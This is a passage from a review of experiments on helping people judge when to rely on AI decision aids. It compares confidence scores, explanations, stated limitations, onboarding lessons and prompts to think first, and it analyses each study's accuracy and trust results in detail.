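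Newer results are mixed. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose to 49.8 per cent when they saw the answer. After the explanation it was 48.8 per cent, although they had become more confident. They had heard that the AI's usual accuracy was about 76 per cent, so many of them probably rejected good advice. The more confident they were at the start, the less likely they were to accept an answer that contradicted theirs. The statistics imply that only about 27 people took part, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

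*Knowing (not) to know* reports a more encouraging result from two experiments in which experts made repeated predictions and could hand any of them over to an AI. The experts who first received explanations of how the AI made its predictions had confidence in their own predictions that more closely matched their performance. They also delegated more often and more effectively.

These explanations may have worked differently from the highlighted words and written arguments. An expert who learns which evidence the AI uses can compare its method with hers, and may also discover a gap in her own competence, such as something important she has been ignoring. People without expertise have less to compare. That may be why explanations helped here and not in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

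### Stated limitations

Developers can also tell users in advance what an aid does badly. This takes little effort and can help before users have seen any errors. But a warning helps with a particular case only if the user can recognise that it applies. For example, a radiologist can act on a warning that the software is less reliable on images from one model of scanner, but not on a general warning that it sometimes makes mistakes.

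Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested a warning with 418 British adults who were not medical experts. Participants saw 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with an AI's score for the chance of melanoma, a score for how reliable its prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. They rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the best estimators earned a bonus.

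Beforehand, one group saw no examples of the AI's predictions. Other groups saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A final group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

The warning had small and inconsistent effects. Ventura and colleagues examined how closely people's trust ratings matched each of six measures of the AI's performance. People who received the warning differed significantly from those who saw no examples on three of the six. The two groups did not differ on a general questionnaire about trust in the system once the researchers accounted for how trusting people had been at the start. People who received the warning also hardly differed from those who saw examples without it.

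People could do little with this warning. They saw each picture only once, so they couldn't rotate or brighten it to see whether the AI's prediction would change. A warning that the AI often misjudged lesions partly covered by hair, for instance, would have been easier to apply.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they read beforehand. Each person saw one of five sets of 15 cases. The set accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the AI's performance, compared with about 3 per cent for the introduction. But much of this difference could arise even if nobody noticed how well the AI was doing. Suppose everyone rated their trust at 70 regardless of the set. The gap would be zero for a set on which the AI was right 70 per cent of the time and 20 points for one on which it was right half the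 time, so the set would account for all the variation.

The trust ratings are a better guide. The set of cases accounted for 6.4 per cent of the variation in them, and the introduction for another 5.4 per cent. People's ratings did not match the AI's performance more closely as they worked through the 15 cases. They never learned which predictions were right, so they had little evidence to judge it by.

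Telling people about a system's limitations can also reassure them. It reassured drivers who knew in advance what could make their car malfunction. It also increased trust among the students in Dzindolet and colleagues' study, though that extra trust was sometimes unwarranted.

A real limitation may also give users no reason to change what they do. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy told half of their participants that the program did not have one of the eight facts they could see, a person's marital status. These participants trusted it about as much as the others did. They were right to, because the program was 83 per cent accurate without that fact and 84 per cent with it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study of an aid for identifying targets in combat. People who knew how reliable the aid was trusted it and relied on it more than those who didn't, though they couldn't tell from a single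 figure which identifications to doubt.

### Lessons on where the aid fails

Users can learn where an aid fails by trial and error, but this takes many cases, and some of the mistakes may be serious. A teacher who already knows the pattern of failures could choose a few cases that show it.

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a way to choose examples that teach people when to rely on an aid. They start with cases whose right answers they know and label each by whether a person or the aid is more likely to get it right. They assume that a learner begins with some habit, such as using the aid whenever she feels unsure, and that each lesson replaces this habit for cases similar enough to the example. A program searches for the example, and the range of similar cases it applies to, that would prevent the most errors.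 It adds that lesson and then searches for the next one.

Choosing lessons one at a time may not produce the best possible set, but Mozannar and colleagues prove that it achieves at least 63 per cent of the reduction in errors that the best set of the same size would achieve. If a learner starts with 30 errors in 100 cases and the best nine lessons would leave her with 10, nine chosen one at a time will leave her with about 17 at most. The proof requires that the same choice, to use the aid or not, is best for every case a lesson covers. It also requires learners to generalise in the way the researchers assume, which real people may not do.

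The researchers tested the method on questions about passages from Wikipedia, using a simulated aid that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. In each of nine lessons, the learner answered a question and then saw the right answer, the aid's answer and whether she should have used the aid. She also saw two similar questions, one where she should use the aid and one where she shouldn't, along with some typical words from questions of that kind. Finally, she wrote down a rule in her own words.

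In a test of 15 further questions, 50 people who had taken the lessons scored an average of 58.2 out of 100, compared with 57.6 for 50 people who had not. But the group without lessons had an advantage, because they could see the aid's answer before deciding whether to use it, while the other group had to decide from the question alone.

Only half of the learners worked out the right rules. Some wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was actually good at questions about musicians. Those who found the right rules scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest. Part of this gap may be because people who are good at finding rules are also good at answering questions. Even the successful learners scored only 53 on the questions they handed to the AI. Applying the rules perfectly would have earned them 100, so these learners must often have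 used the AI on topics it got wrong.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, gave learners rules for when to follow the aid instead of asking them to work out the rules themselves. Their program represents each case as a list of numbers, with similar cases getting similar numbers. It then looks for groups of similar cases in which people could do better by changing how they use the aid. Each group must be large enough to be worth a lesson, and following the aid must be either right for most of its cases or wrong for most of them.

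A language model then reads short descriptions of 15 cases inside each group and five outside it, and writes a description of the group. The program looks for the outside case that best fits this description and the inside case that fits it worst, and asks the language model to revise. One group consisted of pictures of empty motorways at night. The first description mentioned motorways at night in various kinds of weather, but not that they were empty. The program then found a picture of a city street full of cars at night, and after two revisions the description specified a motorway without much traffic.

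In the main experiment, people decided whether blurred photographs taken from cars showed a traffic light. Each group had 50 people, and each person judged 20 pictures. People alone were right 78.5 per cent of the time, and the aid alone was right 79.0 per cent of the time. People with the aid but no lessons were right 77.2 per cent of the time, and those with both were right 82.6 per cent of the time. Those who took the lessons were also faster, at about 6 seconds per picture compared with 8.

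Everyone who used the aid, with or without lessons, first read a card describing it. The card gave the aid's accuracy as 90 per cent on pictures with more than five traffic lights, 62 per cent on those with one to four, and 86 per cent on those with none. But a user couldn't tell which figure applied without knowing whether the picture contained a traffic light, which was the question she was trying to answer. Daytime was easier to recognise, but the figure for daytime or overcast weather was 75 per cent, close to the aid's overall accuracy of 78 per cent. So it isn't surprising that the card alone did not help people beat the aid.

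The lessons may have worked partly because they gave people practice with feedback. Other participants took simpler lessons, in which they practised on examples chosen by a different method and learned whether they and the aid were right, but saw no descriptions of the groups. They scored 80.4 per cent, which is not significantly better than people without lessons, but is also too close to the 82.6 per cent scored with descriptions to show that the descriptions made the difference.

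Advising people on each picture whether to use or ignore the aid helped less than one might expect. People who took the lessons and also saw this advice chose the aid's answer on 66.5 per cent of pictures, compared with 25.5 per cent for those who took the lessons alone. But the group that saw the advice was right only 79.9 per cent of the time, about as often as the aid.

Lessons made no difference in a second experiment, which used multiple-choice questions and GPT-3.5, an early version of the model behind ChatGPT. People working alone were right 53 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 was right 73 per cent of the time. People using GPT-3.5 were right 75 per cent of the time without lessons and 74 per cent with them. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes included statements that it could not answer, so people may already have had some warning of its errors.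 People also had less to contribute, because their own answers were less accurate than the model's.

A good aid may also have no failures worth teaching. For the 2021 study, the researchers first examined a real question-answering program and found only a few small groups of questions on which it tended to fail, which is partly why they used a simulated aid. If the developers update the aid, someone has to check that the old lessons still hold.

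### Thinking before seeing the advice

A user who sees the aid's answer first may never form her own view to compare with it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of making people think for themselves. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Some had to click a button to see a simulated AI's suggestion, some had to give their own answer first, and some had to wait 30 seconds. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The analysis included 199 people.

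The AI picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In these cases, people who were shown its suggestion straight away found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for people with no AI. People given the prompts to think found it 27 per cent of the time, and the share who followed the wrong suggestion fell from 64 to 48 per cent. But over all the meals, people found the right ingredient about equally often with the prompts (57 per cent) and without them (56 per cent).

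They must therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Without the prompts, people averaged 56 per cent overall and 8 per cent on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, which implies about 72 per cent on the rest. With the prompts, the same calculation gives 67. People given the prompts followed wrong suggestions 16 percentage points less often and right ones about 5 points less often. They had become better at telling the two apart, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the losses on right suggestions offset most of the gains on wrong ones.

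In 100 meals, the prompts would prevent about five errors when the AI was wrong and cause about four when it was right. Even though the prompts leave overall accuracy unchanged, they could be valuable if the errors an aid causes do much more harm than those it prevents.

The prompts also made the system less pleasant to use. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated its complexity at 2.95 with the prompts and 2.64 without. Average trust was lower with the prompts (3.72 versus 3.91), as was willingness to use the system frequently (3.62 versus 3.78), though neither difference was statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least.

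Buçinca and colleagues also looked separately at people who said they enjoy mental effort. On meals the AI got wrong, these people chose both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement 11 per cent of the time with the prompts, compared with 2 per cent without them. Other people improved only from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. But among the people who enjoy effort, trust fell with the prompts from 3.89 to 3.56 and willingness to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, while the others' ratings hardly changed.

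Prompts of this kind address misuse, but they could make disuse worse. In several of the medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians who had already committed to a diagnosis rejected most of the AI's corrections.

### Better judgement or just more trust?

If people do better with an aid than either they or the aid could do alone, they must have some idea of when it is right, unless it has also improved their own answers. People given confidence scores did better in this way in two of the experiments. Li and Steyvers' participants were right 78 per cent of the time with an aid that was 66 per cent accurate and had very informative scores. Bansal and colleagues' participants also did better than the aid or people alone when they saw only its answers and confidence scores. People who had the lessons about traffic lights did better than they or the aid could alone too,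 although practice on blurred pictures may have made them better at judging the pictures themselves as well as at using the aid.

Explanations are harder to recommend as a general remedy. Adding them to confidence scores mostly made people accept more advice of every kind, and the more promising results with experts come from explanations of the AI's method as a whole. Prompts to think improved people's judgement of the advice but also made them accept less of it. The evidence is weakest for stating a system's limitations, partly because Ventura and colleagues' participants only rated the AI's predictions and never had to decide whether to follow them.

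Most participants in these comparisons were doing unfamiliar tasks online for small payments. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 articles on attempts to match users' trust to what a system can do. None reported a study in a real workplace, and only eight of the laboratory studies explicitly recruited experts. A radiologist knows far more about her task than most participants knew about theirs, so she may be better able to spot a bad explanation. But with forty scans left to read in an hour, she is unlikely to accept a 30-second wait before each one.
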